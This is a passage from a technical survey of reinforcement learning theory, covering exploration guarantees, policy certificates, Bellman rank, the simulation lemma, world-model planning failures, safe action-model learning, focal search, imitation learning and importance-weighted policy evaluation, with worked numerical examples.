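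UCB-VI does not meet this standard, because its bonus contains the logarithm of the total number of episodes. The bonus for an action it isn't trying slowly rises, so the algorithm keeps returning to every action. Dann and colleagues' UBEV uses a bonus that depends only on how often it has tried the action, so it can permanently abandon a bad one. In simulations with 5, 50 and 200 states, UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCB-VI that differed in little besides the bonus.

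The drawback is that UBEV may abandon the best action, with probability up to δ. Dann and colleagues prove that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable, because a learner that tries an action only finitely often always has some chance of having misjudged it. Its regret, averaged over all runs including the unlucky ones, then grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

### A bound before each episode

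All these guarantees cover a whole run, so a user can't tell from them how good the current policy is. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, designed algorithms that report, before each episode, a range for the current policy's value and a limit on how far that value is from the best possible.

An optimistic algorithm's planning step already gives an upper limit on the optimal value. Repeating the calculation for the chosen policy, with the uncertainty subtracted instead of added, gives a lower limit on that policy's value. If the two limits for the delivery robot are 0.99 and 0.91, the policy's value is within 0.08 of the optimum. A firm that requires 0.95 could send a human courier until the lower limit reaches that level. The learner can also stop as soon as the gap between the limits is below ε and return that policy, instead of picking one at random.

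The probability that every certificate in the run is correct is at least 1 − δ. The certificates concern average reward, so a robot with a certified value of at least 0.95 can still lose an individual parcel.

### Guarantees that adapt to the problem

Worst-case bounds must hold even for environments that contain a secret combination. A learner should need far fewer episodes in an easier environment, such as one where the best policy beats its rivals by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the environment, with expected regret on the order of √(SAH²Kv*), where v* is the value of the best policy. For the delivery robot, v* is 0.98 instead of the maximum of 20, which cuts the number of episodes needed by a factor of about 20. With 81 states and 4 actions, the formula still gives about 79 million deliveries to bring the average loss down to 0.04 of a parcel, half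 the difference between the two routes.

Other researchers ask how fast a learner can identify the single best policy. *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gave the first such bound that adapts to the environment when the learner must travel to the states it wants to test. The bound applies in the limit as δ goes to zero. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reaches the best possible rate in the same limit with a computationally efficient algorithm. Its bound does not show how the number of episodes depends on S, A or H, and the paper leaves tight bounds for moderate confidence open.

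*Non-Asymptotic Best Policy Identification Guarantees in Online Reinforcement Learning* gives the first bounds for one such algorithm, Navigate and Stop, that don't require δ to be close to zero, in environments with deterministic rewards. The algorithm learns from a single continuing run, so the bounds are on the number of steps instead of episodes. Earlier analyses had found only the "characteristic time", which determines how fast the number of steps grows with ln(1/δ) as δ approaches zero. The new bounds also depend on how well connected the states are, since a learner may have to cross the whole environment to reach the action it needs to test.

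Most of the other guarantees rely on episodes that restart from the beginning. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no online method can guarantee a good policy from a polynomial number of steps when experience is one unbroken run and the score is the long-run average reward.

### When there are too many states to count

UCB-VI keeps a count for every state, which is impractical for a robot that sees through a camera. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ values, so the robot will almost never see the same image twice. It has to generalise from similar images, usually with a neural network.

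Without further assumptions, generalising does not help enough. Let X be the set of states and Π the list of policies from which the learner chooses. In the worst case, any learner needs on the order of

min{A^H, |Π|, |X|A} / ε²

episodes. The tree of forks ending in doors shows why. Build the tree with as many doors as the smallest of the three numbers allows. Behind each door is a reward of 1 with probability ½, except for one door where the probability is ½ + ε. The learner must open each door about 1/ε² times to tell whether it is the better one.

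Each number in the formula corresponds to a simple strategy. The learner can try random sequences of actions, test every policy on the list, or study every action in every state. Apart from smaller factors, no method can be guaranteed to succeed in all environments with less data than the most efficient of these three strategies needs.

Suppose the camera robot has 10 actions and a horizon of 20, and its policy is a network with a million weights of 32 bits each. The list then holds up to 2^(32,000,000) policies. The smallest of the three numbers is A^H = 10²⁰, so a tolerance of ε = 0.1 requires about 10²² episodes. A supervised learner with an equally long list needs about 4.4 billion examples, less than a trillionth as many, because the number it needs grows with ln|Π|.

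In supervised learning, a single number called the VC dimension determines whether a learner can succeed on every distribution. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) proposes a counterpart, the spanning capacity, that depends only on the list of policies. It is roughly the largest number of state-action pairs that policies on the list can reach at one step of any deterministic environment. The spanning capacity determines how many samples a learner needs if a simulator lets it restart from chosen states. A learner that must begin every episode at the start can fail even when the spanning capacity is small. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) shows that expert help is not always enough either, by constructing a case where a learner with a simulator and an expert to question must still find one hidden policy or make on the order of 2^H queries,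 where H is the number of steps in an episode.

So a useful guarantee for a large environment has to assume something about the environment itself.

### Linear MDPs

The simplest such assumption is that the environment is a linear MDP. Every state and action has a known list of d numbers, its features φ(s,a), and these determine both rewards and transitions:

r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s′)

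The learner does not know θ or μ. Suppose every action sends a robot into one of ten zones. An action's features are the probabilities of entering each zone, which the robot knows. It doesn't know the zones' rewards (θ) or how likely each exact state is after it enters a zone (μ). There may be billions of states, but the consequences of every action are a mixture of the unknown consequences of entering each of the ten zones.

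This makes planning manageable because the expected value of an action is then a weighted sum of its d features, whatever values the next states have. The learner has only d weights to estimate at each step. It estimates them by regression, adds a bonus for combinations of features that are rare in its data, and plans backwards as UCB-VI does. Steier reports that this method needs on the order of d³H⁴/ε² episodes, a result of Jin, Yang and Wang.

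With 10 features, H = 20 and ε = 1, the formula gives 160 million episodes, regardless of the number of states. The table-based bound was 8 million for 100 states and 10 actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the linear bound is smaller only when SA exceeds d³H, which here means more than 20,000 state-action pairs.

### Bellman rank and Bellman-Eluder dimension

Few environments are exactly linear in features known beforehand. More general measures of complexity start from a set F of candidate value functions, such as all the functions that one neural network can represent. Each candidate predicts the total reward from taking an action through the end of the episode. For the true optimal function, this prediction equals the expected reward of the step plus the function's expected highest prediction for the next state. A candidate's Bellman error is the difference between these two quantities.

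The Bellman rank, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2017, is based on a table for one step of the episode, with a row for every policy and a column for every candidate. Each entry is the candidate's average Bellman error on the states that the policy reaches. The rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be computed as weighted sums.

A low rank allows the learner to eliminate candidates quickly:

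- The learner picks the remaining candidate that promises the highest value and runs the policy that follows it.
- If the policy earns what the candidate promised, the learner stops. The true function is still on the list and promised no more, so the policy must be near-optimal.
- If it earns less, the shortfall equals the candidate's Bellman errors added up over the episode, so at least one step has a sizeable error. The learner collects data at that step and removes every candidate with a large average error there.

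Each failure adds a row that the earlier rows did not determine, and a low-rank table has few such rows. The number of episodes is polynomial in the rank, A, H, ln|F| and 1/ε, with no direct dependence on the number of states. Suppose every camera image shows which of its 81 states the delivery robot is in. A policy's row then depends only on how often the policy visits each state, so the rank is at most 81 however many images there are.

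Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi later replaced the rank with the Bellman-Eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of state distributions where each distribution gives some candidate a large Bellman error, even though that candidate had small errors on all the earlier ones. Steier calls a low Bellman-Eluder dimension the broadest sufficient condition for learning with rich classes of functions.

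### Why having the right answer on the list is not enough

A supervised learner can succeed with few examples if its list of candidate rules includes the correct one. The corresponding condition in reinforcement learning is that F contains the optimal value function. The tree of doors meets this condition when F has one candidate function for each possible location of the reward, but the learner still has to open about half of the doors. The Bellman rank is very large in this example because policies that lead to different doors have unrelated rows.

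A second difficulty is that a reinforcement learner fits its value function to targets that depend on its own errors. In supervised learning the examples include the right answers, but a reinforcement learner never sees the optimal value of an action. It sees only a reward and a next state, so it uses its current value function to estimate the reward from the rest of the episode.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. There are two states, every reward is zero, and both states always lead to the second. The candidates assign value w to the first state and 2w to the second, for any number w, so they include the correct values, at w = 0. With a discount factor of 0.95, the learner computes the target 0.95 × 2w for both states and fits a new w by least squares, weighting the two states equally. The new w is 1.14 times the old one, so any initial error, however small, grows by 14% in every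 round and is nearly 14 times as large after 20 rounds.

The targets are the same for both states, but no candidate except zero has that form. Many theorems therefore assume completeness, which means that the target computed from any candidate on the list is also on the list. Linear MDPs have this property. Enlarging the list can destroy completeness. In the example, a list with only the zero function is complete, but adding the other values of w makes it incomplete. Under this theory, a bigger network is therefore not always a safer choice.

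### Hidden states and computing time

So far we have assumed that the learner can see the state. If two corridors look the same to a robot's camera, the robot has to work out where it is from what it has seen and done, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

A combination lock shows how much harder learning can be when the state is hidden. If the combination has 10 digits and the learner can see at once when a digit is wrong, it can find the combination one digit at a time, in at most about 100 attempts. If nothing visible changes until the end, it may have to try all 10¹⁰ combinations. The hidden version needs only two states at each step, "correct so far" and "already wrong", so a problem can be this hard even with few states. Guarantees of efficient learning with hidden states need an extra assumption, typically that observations reveal enough about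 the state within a few steps.

Computing time is a separate obstacle, because a bound on the number of episodes does not limit the computation between them. UCB-VI does well here. Chen and colleagues compare its computation per episode to solving a known MDP, which takes about 2 million multiplications in the example with 100 states. The elimination method for low Bellman rank has to find the most optimistic candidate that has passed every test so far. A computer can check a short list one by one, but nobody has an efficient way to find that candidate exactly among all the functions a large neural network can represent. Some adaptive methods have a similar limitation. For example, the 2021 navigation paper assumes access to a solver for a difficult optimisation problem.

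### What can be tested on a deep network

A developer who wants to apply one of these theorems to a deep network can check some of the theorem's assumptions by looking at how the task is set up. These include the number of actions, the range of the rewards, the length of an episode and whether each episode restarts. The developer can also partly test whether the network's input fully describes the state. If adding earlier observations improves predictions of what happens next, the input is missing information about the state.

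Steier warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can create misleading confidence, and proposes a test of the linear assumption. The developer first freezes the features, because the theorem assumes that they don't change during learning. The developer then collects data with a random policy, fits value functions to the features by regression, and measures the Bellman errors on held-out data. If the errors grow with the horizon, the features are inadequate. Randomness in the environment complicates the measurement, since even the correct value function can show an error on a single unlucky transition. A simulator that can repeat the same action from the same state helps.

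Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it. For example, a random policy in the combination lock almost never gets far, so its data contain nothing about the states that matter. Completeness is even harder to check because it concerns every function the network could represent, including those that training never visits, and Steier says it can rarely be checked in practice. Bellman rank and Bellman-Eluder dimension range over all policies and functions, so a sample of them can give a lower bound on the rank but can't show that it is low. No test can directly establish that the optimal value function is on the list, because the learner has yet to find that function.

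A developer can evaluate a finished policy without most of these assumptions by running it many times and averaging the reward. This measures the policy's value under the test conditions, but not how much better another policy might be.

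## Planning with a learned model

Testing every candidate policy on a real robot takes time and can damage the robot. A planner can instead test policies in a learned model, which is an estimate, made from data, of how the environment responds to actions. Researchers often call such a model a world model when it is built from neural networks. The model has to predict whole runs accurately, but small errors at each step add up.

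### How errors add up

The usual measure of a model's error is the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of next states. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If a robot slips in 10% of attempts and the model predicts 9.9%, the distance is 0.001.

Suppose the distance is at most ε for every state and action, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model has the rewards right. Imagine running one policy in the environment and in the model side by side, with the random outcomes matched as closely as possible. From a shared state, the two runs move to different next states with probability at most ε. Step h comes after h − 1 moves, so by then the runs have separated with probability at most (h − 1)ε. Runs that are still together earn the same reward, and separated runs differ by at most 1 per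 step, so the average rewards at step h differ by at most (h − 1)ε. Adding this up over the episode gives the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh:

error in a policy's value ≤ ε(0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2, or about H²ε/2

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the model's estimate of a policy's value can be off by 4.95, out of a possible 100. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples this error.

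The sum slightly overcounts, because two runs can separate for the first time only once. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) corrects this by using the fact that the runs are still together at step h with probability at least (1 − ε)^(h−1), which lowers the limit to 4.79 in the example. The correction matters more in long runs. With H = 3,000, the usual formula allows an error of about 4,500, which is more than the 3,000 that any policy could earn, while the sharper one allows about 2,050. The sharper formula cannot be improved further, because the error can reach its limit exactly. This happens when a machine earns 1 per step and never breaks down, but the model predicts a breakdown with probability 0.001 at each step.

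Lobel and Parr also show that a planner that picks the policy with the highest value in its model loses at most twice the model's error in value. If that error is at most 4.95, the model may undervalue the truly best policy by 4.95 and overvalue the chosen one by 4.95, so the planner can lose up to 9.9.

### How planners exploit a model's mistakes

The lemma assumes a small error for every state and action. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) needs only a small average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. This helps if the policy is already fixed. A planner, however, compares many policies, and this version covers its final choice only if the average error is small for every policy it might choose.

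Recorded data rarely ensure this. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely visited shortcut is safe, because the data contain none of the forklifts that use it. The planner then chooses the shortcut because it looks fast. Delgrange proposes a verifier that would mark such routes as uncertified.

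Choosing the plan with the highest predicted value can cause overestimates, even if the model is right on average. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that each have a true value of 50, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The chosen plan will have a predicted value of about 56.5. With a million plans, it would be about 59.7, so the extra search increases the overestimate without finding a better plan.

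In practice, more search can also make the plan worse. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested planners on published world models that predict features of camera images. In a task called Wall, the planner had to steer through a door between two rooms. It sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled new sequences similar to those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. Its plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, although the predicted cost had kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved.

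Tian and colleagues ran the same test on 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The predicted cost barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on the Wall task but not on a robot-arm task, where most failures came from combinations of ordinary actions whose outcomes the model mispredicted.

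They then added a check to the planner. A small network estimates which movement would lead from each predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match these estimates. This raised success on Wall to 76%, but there is no theorem about how many bad plans still pass the check. Part of the problem was that some position labels in the training data disagreed with the images. A model retrained on corrected labels solved 82%.

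Other researchers change how they train the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) retrains the model on trajectories that the planner produces. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) treat training as a game. An opponent looks for the policy whose value the model predicts least accurately, and the learner corrects the model on that policy. They prove that the opponent's task is a reinforcement learning problem with the model's one-step error as the reward. In their experiments, this method reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for planning.

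Their goal is weaker than accurate prediction, because a model can leave out the static on a background television and still give every policy its correct value. But correcting the model requires collecting real data where the opponent's policies go, which for the delivery robot could include the stairwell.

### Certainty equivalence

A planner with enough data on every state and action can safely treat its estimated model as exact, an approach called certainty equivalence. The method usually assumes a simulator that can start from any state. The learner tries every combination of state, action and step N times, estimates the transition probabilities, and plans backwards from the last step as UCB-VI does. Unlike UCB-VI, it needs no bonus for uncertainty, because it has tried every combination equally often.

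Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, found a simple proof that this works. Choose one of the N recorded outcomes for each combination. The result is a small deterministic environment, which they call a world. With two states, two actions, three steps and N = 3, there are 12 combinations and 3¹², or 531,441, worlds. The proof then has four steps:

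- A policy's value in the estimated model equals its average value over all the worlds, because each recorded outcome appears in equally many of them.
- In any single world, the policy's value is on average correct, though it may be far off.
- The worlds can be grouped into batches of N that share no recorded outcomes. Each batch gives N independent estimates, so its average is probably close to the true value. The same probability bound holds for the average over all batches.
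- There are A^(SH) policies. If N is large enough, the probability that the model misjudges any of them by more than ε/2 is at most δ.

The last step rules out harmful exploitation, because the planner has no badly misjudged policy to find. The sufficient number of trials per combination is

N = (2H²/ε²) × ln(S·A^(SH)/δ)

Multiplying by the SAH combinations gives a total on the order of (SAH³/ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + SH ln A). The previous bound for this method was on the order of (SAH⁴/ε²) × ln(SAH/δ). When δ is very small, the new bound is smaller by a factor of H, and Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then improve on it by more than a constant factor. They also need only the total reward to be bounded, so individual rewards may be large or negative.

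How small δ must be for the new bound to be lower depends on the problem. With 5 states, 10 actions and H = 20, the new bound is lower at δ = 0.001, ignoring constants. With 100 states, it is lower only when δ is below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is far smaller than any user needs.

The older bound also shows that the simulation lemma can be too pessimistic. The bound requires on the order of H³/ε² trials per combination, which grows only logarithmically with the number of states S, whereas estimating a distribution over S next states to a small total variation distance can take a number of trials proportional to S. A model can therefore be good enough for planning even when most of its individual probabilities are badly wrong, because random errors in different directions largely cancel out in a policy's value.

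### Planning by sampling

Certainty equivalence still has to visit every state, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. In 2002 Kearns, Mansour and Ng published sparse sampling, a method that plans only for the state the robot is in. It needs a model that can produce random next states.

From the current state, the planner draws C next states for each action, then does the same from each of those states, and so on for H steps. It then works backwards through this tree. The estimated value of an action is its reward plus the average value of its C sampled next states, and the value of a state is that of its best action. The planner takes the best action at the root, observes the next state, and builds a new tree from it.

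The calculation does not depend on the total number of states. An average of C random values is probably close to the true average however many different values were possible, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. But with A actions and H steps of lookahead, the tree has about (AC)^H branches. With 4 actions and C = 10, looking 3 steps ahead takes 64,000 samples at the deepest level, and looking 20 steps ahead takes about 10³². The guarantee is therefore practical only when looking a few steps ahead is enough.

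Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues describe the trajectory tree, a related method by the same three researchers. It draws only one next state per action at each point, so the tree has A^H endings. A planner can estimate any policy's value from one tree by following the branches the policy would choose, and averaging over many trees makes the estimate reliable. The planner can reuse the same trees for every policy. If the total reward is at most 1, about 4,150 trees are enough to find a policy within 0.1 of the best among a million, with δ = 0.001. With 4 actions and 20 steps, though, each tree has more than a trillion endings.

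If the samples come from a learned model, both methods find a good policy for that model. The simulation lemma still bounds how well that policy performs in reality.

### Action models that produce only working plans

Many planners for logistics and robotics use symbolic actions. A state is a list of facts, such as "the truck is at A". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are facts it makes true. Writing preconditions and effects by hand is laborious, so researchers try to learn them from recordings of plans that worked.

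Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, ask for a model whose plans never fail. They have in mind tasks such as delivering drugs with tiny robots inside a patient's body, where a second attempt may be impossible. Their method uses two rules for each action:

- Keep as a precondition every fact that held each time the action was carried out.
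- Record as an effect every fact that the action was seen to change.

The following example adapts theirs. A truck drives between depots A, B and C. The state consists of the truck's location, the parcel's location, and whether the gate at B is open. In the only recording, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the parcel, drives to C and unloads it, and the gate stays shut throughout. The learned model then allows the drive from A to B only if the truck is at A, the parcel is at B and the gate is shut.

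In a second recording, the truck drives from A through B to C while the parcel stays at A, again with the gate shut. The parcel's position differs between the recordings, so it cannot be a precondition for either drive, and the method drops it. The planner can now send the truck from A to C while the parcel is at C, which neither recording shows. It still cannot plan a drive with the gate open, because the gate was shut in both recordings.

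This refusal prevents wrong predictions when an action has an effect that the recordings don't show. Suppose that arriving at B automatically shuts the gate. The model omits this effect because the gate was already shut in every recording, but it allows the drive only when the gate is shut and the effect would change nothing. The general proof uses the same reasoning. A true precondition held in every recording, so the method keeps it. If an effect never showed up, the fact it sets was already true every time, so the method keeps that fact as a precondition. Every action the model allows therefore works and has exactly the predicted result.

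The method's cost is that it sometimes finds no plan when one exists. Stern and Juba prove that the following number of recordings is enough to solve all but an ε share of solvable problems, with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ (2A ln d/ε) × (n + log₂(2A/δ))

Here A is the number of actions, n the number of state variables, and d the largest number of values a variable can have. The truck example has 12 actions, 3 variables and d = 4, so ε = δ = 0.05 requires about 7,900 recordings. An unlucky set of recordings can increase the share of unsolved problems, but it cannot make a plan fail.

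*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) reduces the number of recordings needed by learning one rule for driving between any two places. In a similar truck domain, 324 recordings are enough for the same ε and δ, regardless of the number of places. In tests on twelve standard planning domains, the method learned the complete correct model from at most two recordings.

A plan from such a model is always correct, but a "no plan" answer is less reliable. If 90% of problems are solvable and ε = 0.05, about 31% of the "no plan" answers are wrong. Reducing that share to 5% requires an ε of about 0.006 and more than eight times as many recordings. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) adds a second, optimistic model that allows every action the data have not ruled out, so if this model also yields no plan, none exists.

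Safety requires recordings that are free of errors and show every relevant fact. The basic method also requires each action to have a fixed result and a simple list of preconditions. If the truck also needs a charged battery and the state omits the battery, a "safe" plan can fail. The guarantee of solving most problems also requires new problems to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

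Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) handles effects that occur only in some circumstances, and *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) learns such effects by exploring. *SkillWrapper* (2025) invents the facts used to model robot skills. It proves that, if the learned model is correct, its plans work and it misses no working plan.

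*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to quantities such as fuel or load. If an action's preconditions are linear inequalities and the action worked in two states, it also works in every state on the straight line between those states. The extended method therefore allows an action anywhere inside the smallest convex shape around the recorded states where it worked.

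Safety can be far more limiting when preconditions involve numbers. Mordoch and colleagues show that no safe method can be guaranteed to solve most problems if the preconditions may include unknown linear conditions on two quantities, such as x ≤ y. For example, if all the states in which an action works lie on a circle, each new one falls outside the convex hull of those already seen. An unknown linear condition could rule out the new state, so a safe method can't use the action there. Safe methods can still learn separate limits on each quantity, such as "fuel between 10 and 50".

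### Search with a learned heuristic

Even with a correct action model, a planner has to find a low-cost plan among a vast number of possible ones. The standard algorithm, A*, keeps a list of partial plans and repeatedly extends the one with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. If h never overestimates the remaining cost (such an h is called admissible), the first complete plan that A* selects has the lowest possible cost. A faster variant, weighted A*, multiplies h by a number w above 1, and its plan costs at most w times the minimum.

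A neural network trained on solved problems can be a much better guide than a handwritten heuristic, but it can overestimate the distance to the goal. Suppose a route through a corridor has length 10 and one through a yard has length 30. If the network estimates 40 for the rest of the corridor route, A* completes the yard route first and returns a plan three times as long as the shortest one. This can happen even if the network is accurate on average, because a long route requires many estimates and any of them could be too high.

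Focal search avoids the problem by using two heuristics. An admissible one determines which partial plans are eligible, namely those whose f is at most w times the lowest f on the list. The learned one chooses among them. *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (2025) gives the short proof:

cost of the plan ≤ w × lowest f ≤ w × cost of the cheapest plan

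The second inequality holds because the list always contains a prefix of an optimal plan, and with an admissible heuristic that prefix's f-value never exceeds the plan's full cost. With w = 1.2, the search can't select the yard route before the corridor route is complete, because the yard route's cost of 30 exceeds the limit of 12.

The learned heuristic does not appear in the proof, so it can be arbitrarily wrong without affecting the bound on cost. *Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search* (2021) uses this freedom to guide the search with a learned policy. Poor guidance can still make the search slow. *Revisiting Bounded-Suboptimal Safe Interval Path Planning* (2020) notes that one version of focal search may revisit states so often that its running time grows exponentially with the number of states.

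Focal search's suboptimality bound is relative to the optimal plan in the planner's model. If a learned model wrongly includes a path through a locked door, focal search can return a plan that is within 20% of optimal in the model but fails when the robot reaches the door.

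## Learning and judging policies from recorded data

Hospitals, shops and robot operators often have years of records but cannot let a learner experiment on their patients, customers or machines. A learner can use these records to copy whoever made the decisions, to estimate how a different policy would have performed, or to look for a better one.

### Copying an expert

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning with the recorded states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. Suppose a program learns to copy a courier who steered the delivery robot by remote control, and on the states in her runs it picks a different action from hers a fraction ε of the time. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the run's length.

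To derive their bound, let a run have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and imagine the courier and the clone driving side by side with the same luck. They stay together until the clone first picks a different action. The chance that this ever happens is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε. After that the clone may be anywhere, and the rest of the run can cost it at most T more than the courier. So

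extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the extra cost is 100, which is already the highest total cost any policy can have. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for a clone that is right 99% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1 would require an error rate of one in 10,000.

A clone can do this badly. If it always takes the wrong turn out of the depot and copies the courier perfectly at the other 99 steps, its error rate is 1%, yet it may lose every parcel. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a milder example, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The program errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item. When it must use its own previous answer, one error makes all later answers wrong until a second error cancels it. The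 paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps for this case.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The clone fails because its training data contain only places where the courier went. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to add the places where the clone goes:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's runs.
2. Let the current policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
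3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those states.
4. Add her answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation runs.

The guarantee now uses the error rate ε on the learner's own states. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares runs in which the learner takes the first 0, 1, 2, ..., T steps and the expert takes the rest. Each run gives the learner one more action than the run before. That action differs from the expert's with some probability, and when it does, it adds at most u to the cost. Adding these increases over all T steps gives an extra cost of at most uTε. If the courier can repair any wrong turn at a cost of 3, the limit for T = 100 and ε = 0.01 falls from 100 to 3.

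DAgger still has to make ε small. In each round, the current policy's error on its own states counts as its loss, and retraining on all past data keeps the average loss close to that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one policy in the sequence does as well as the average. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to uT. If no candidate policy can copy the courier in the odd places the robot reaches, ε stays large. The method also needs an expert with time to answer, and it lets partly trained policies control the robot. Near the stairwell, where one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u is close to T and DAgger's advantage disappears.

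### Counting whole runs

For over a decade, researchers took the T² growth as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of this growth came from measuring errors one step at a time.

The reason is the same as for the parcel photographs, with each whole run counted as one example. Suppose the expert's policy is on a list of fixed rules, and the learner picks any rule that matches every recorded action. A rule that would depart from the expert in more than 1% of runs is unlikely to match all the actions in many recordings. For a list of 2²⁰ rules and δ = 0.001, about 2,080 runs are again enough to eliminate all such rules. The chosen rule departs from the expert in at most 1% of runs, so it loses at most 1% of the largest possible total reward, whether a run has 20 steps or 2,000. The first recording would rule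 out the clone that always leaves the depot the wrong way.

Foster and colleagues prove a general version for candidates that output probabilities, as neural networks do. The learner minimises the logarithmic loss, a standard training objective that penalises low probabilities on the expert's actions. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the loss in value is at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

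where R is the largest total reward, |Π| the number of candidates and n the number of runs. In the same example this requires about 17,200 runs. Foster and colleagues also trained clones for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the loss, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the length of the run.

They prove that no method can improve on this growth rate for every list of policies, even if it can question the expert. But the rate depends on T again if the policy has a separate rule for each step, because ln|Π| then grows in proportion to T, and in that case questioning the expert can help.

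Being able to ask the expert questions also helps when the expert makes mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step, while the learner wants to match the expert without the noise. A learner that has only recordings needs a number of T-step runs that grows like (1 − η)^(−T), a factor of about five billion for η = 0.2 and T = 100. If the learner can ask the noisy expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, the number grows only polynomially with T.

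They tested this on language models that add 31 numbers modulo 7, with an expert that was either clean or corrupted 20% of the time. If the noise affects each of the 31 steps independently, only about one demonstration in 1,000 is free of it. Their method, in which the expert comments on the student's attempts, did about as well as cloning when the expert was clean and far better when it was noisy. They saw the same pattern on school mathematics problems, where they added noise by making the expert model's word choices more random.

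### When actions are continuous

A robot arm chooses forces and angles, and no imitator reproduces an angle of 12.3071 degrees exactly, so by the measure used so far it errs at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small differences in such actions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. They construct tasks in which any smooth, simple imitator's error in use is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the achievable training error, up to a fixed cap. 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

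In these tasks, the effect of any disturbance fades quickly, with or without the expert steering. Imitation is still hard because the recordings fit two different physical systems, each with its own expert, and copying one expert's reactions in the other's system turns small deviations into large ones. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert.

Engineers already use a technique called action chunking that gets around this result. The policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the results in between, so it can't react to its own small errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this avoids exponential error growth if the system is stable on its own. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system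 is stable only under the expert's control, no method can succeed in general from ordinary recordings. For that case, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data show how she recovers. They prove that this works without asking her anything later.

### Estimating a new policy's value from old runs

A firm with records from one policy may want to know how another would have performed. Importance weighting answers this by counting each recorded run more or less heavily, depending on how likely the new policy was to produce it:

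estimate = average of (total reward × product over steps of π(a|s)/μ(a|s))

Here μ(a|s) is the probability that the recorded policy took action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the same probability for the new policy. A run that is twice as likely under the new policy counts double. The estimate is right on average if the firm knows μ and the recorded policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

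An estimate that is right on average can still be far off when episodes are long. Suppose the recorded actions were chosen at random from two options at each step, and the new policy is a fixed rule for 20 steps. As with the 20 forks in a row, only one episode in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, matches the rule on average. A matching episode gets a weight of 1,048,576 and all others get zero. With a million recorded deliveries, there is a 39% chance that none matches, and the estimate is then zero however good the rule is. If exactly one matches and its parcel arrives, the estimated delivery rate is 105%.

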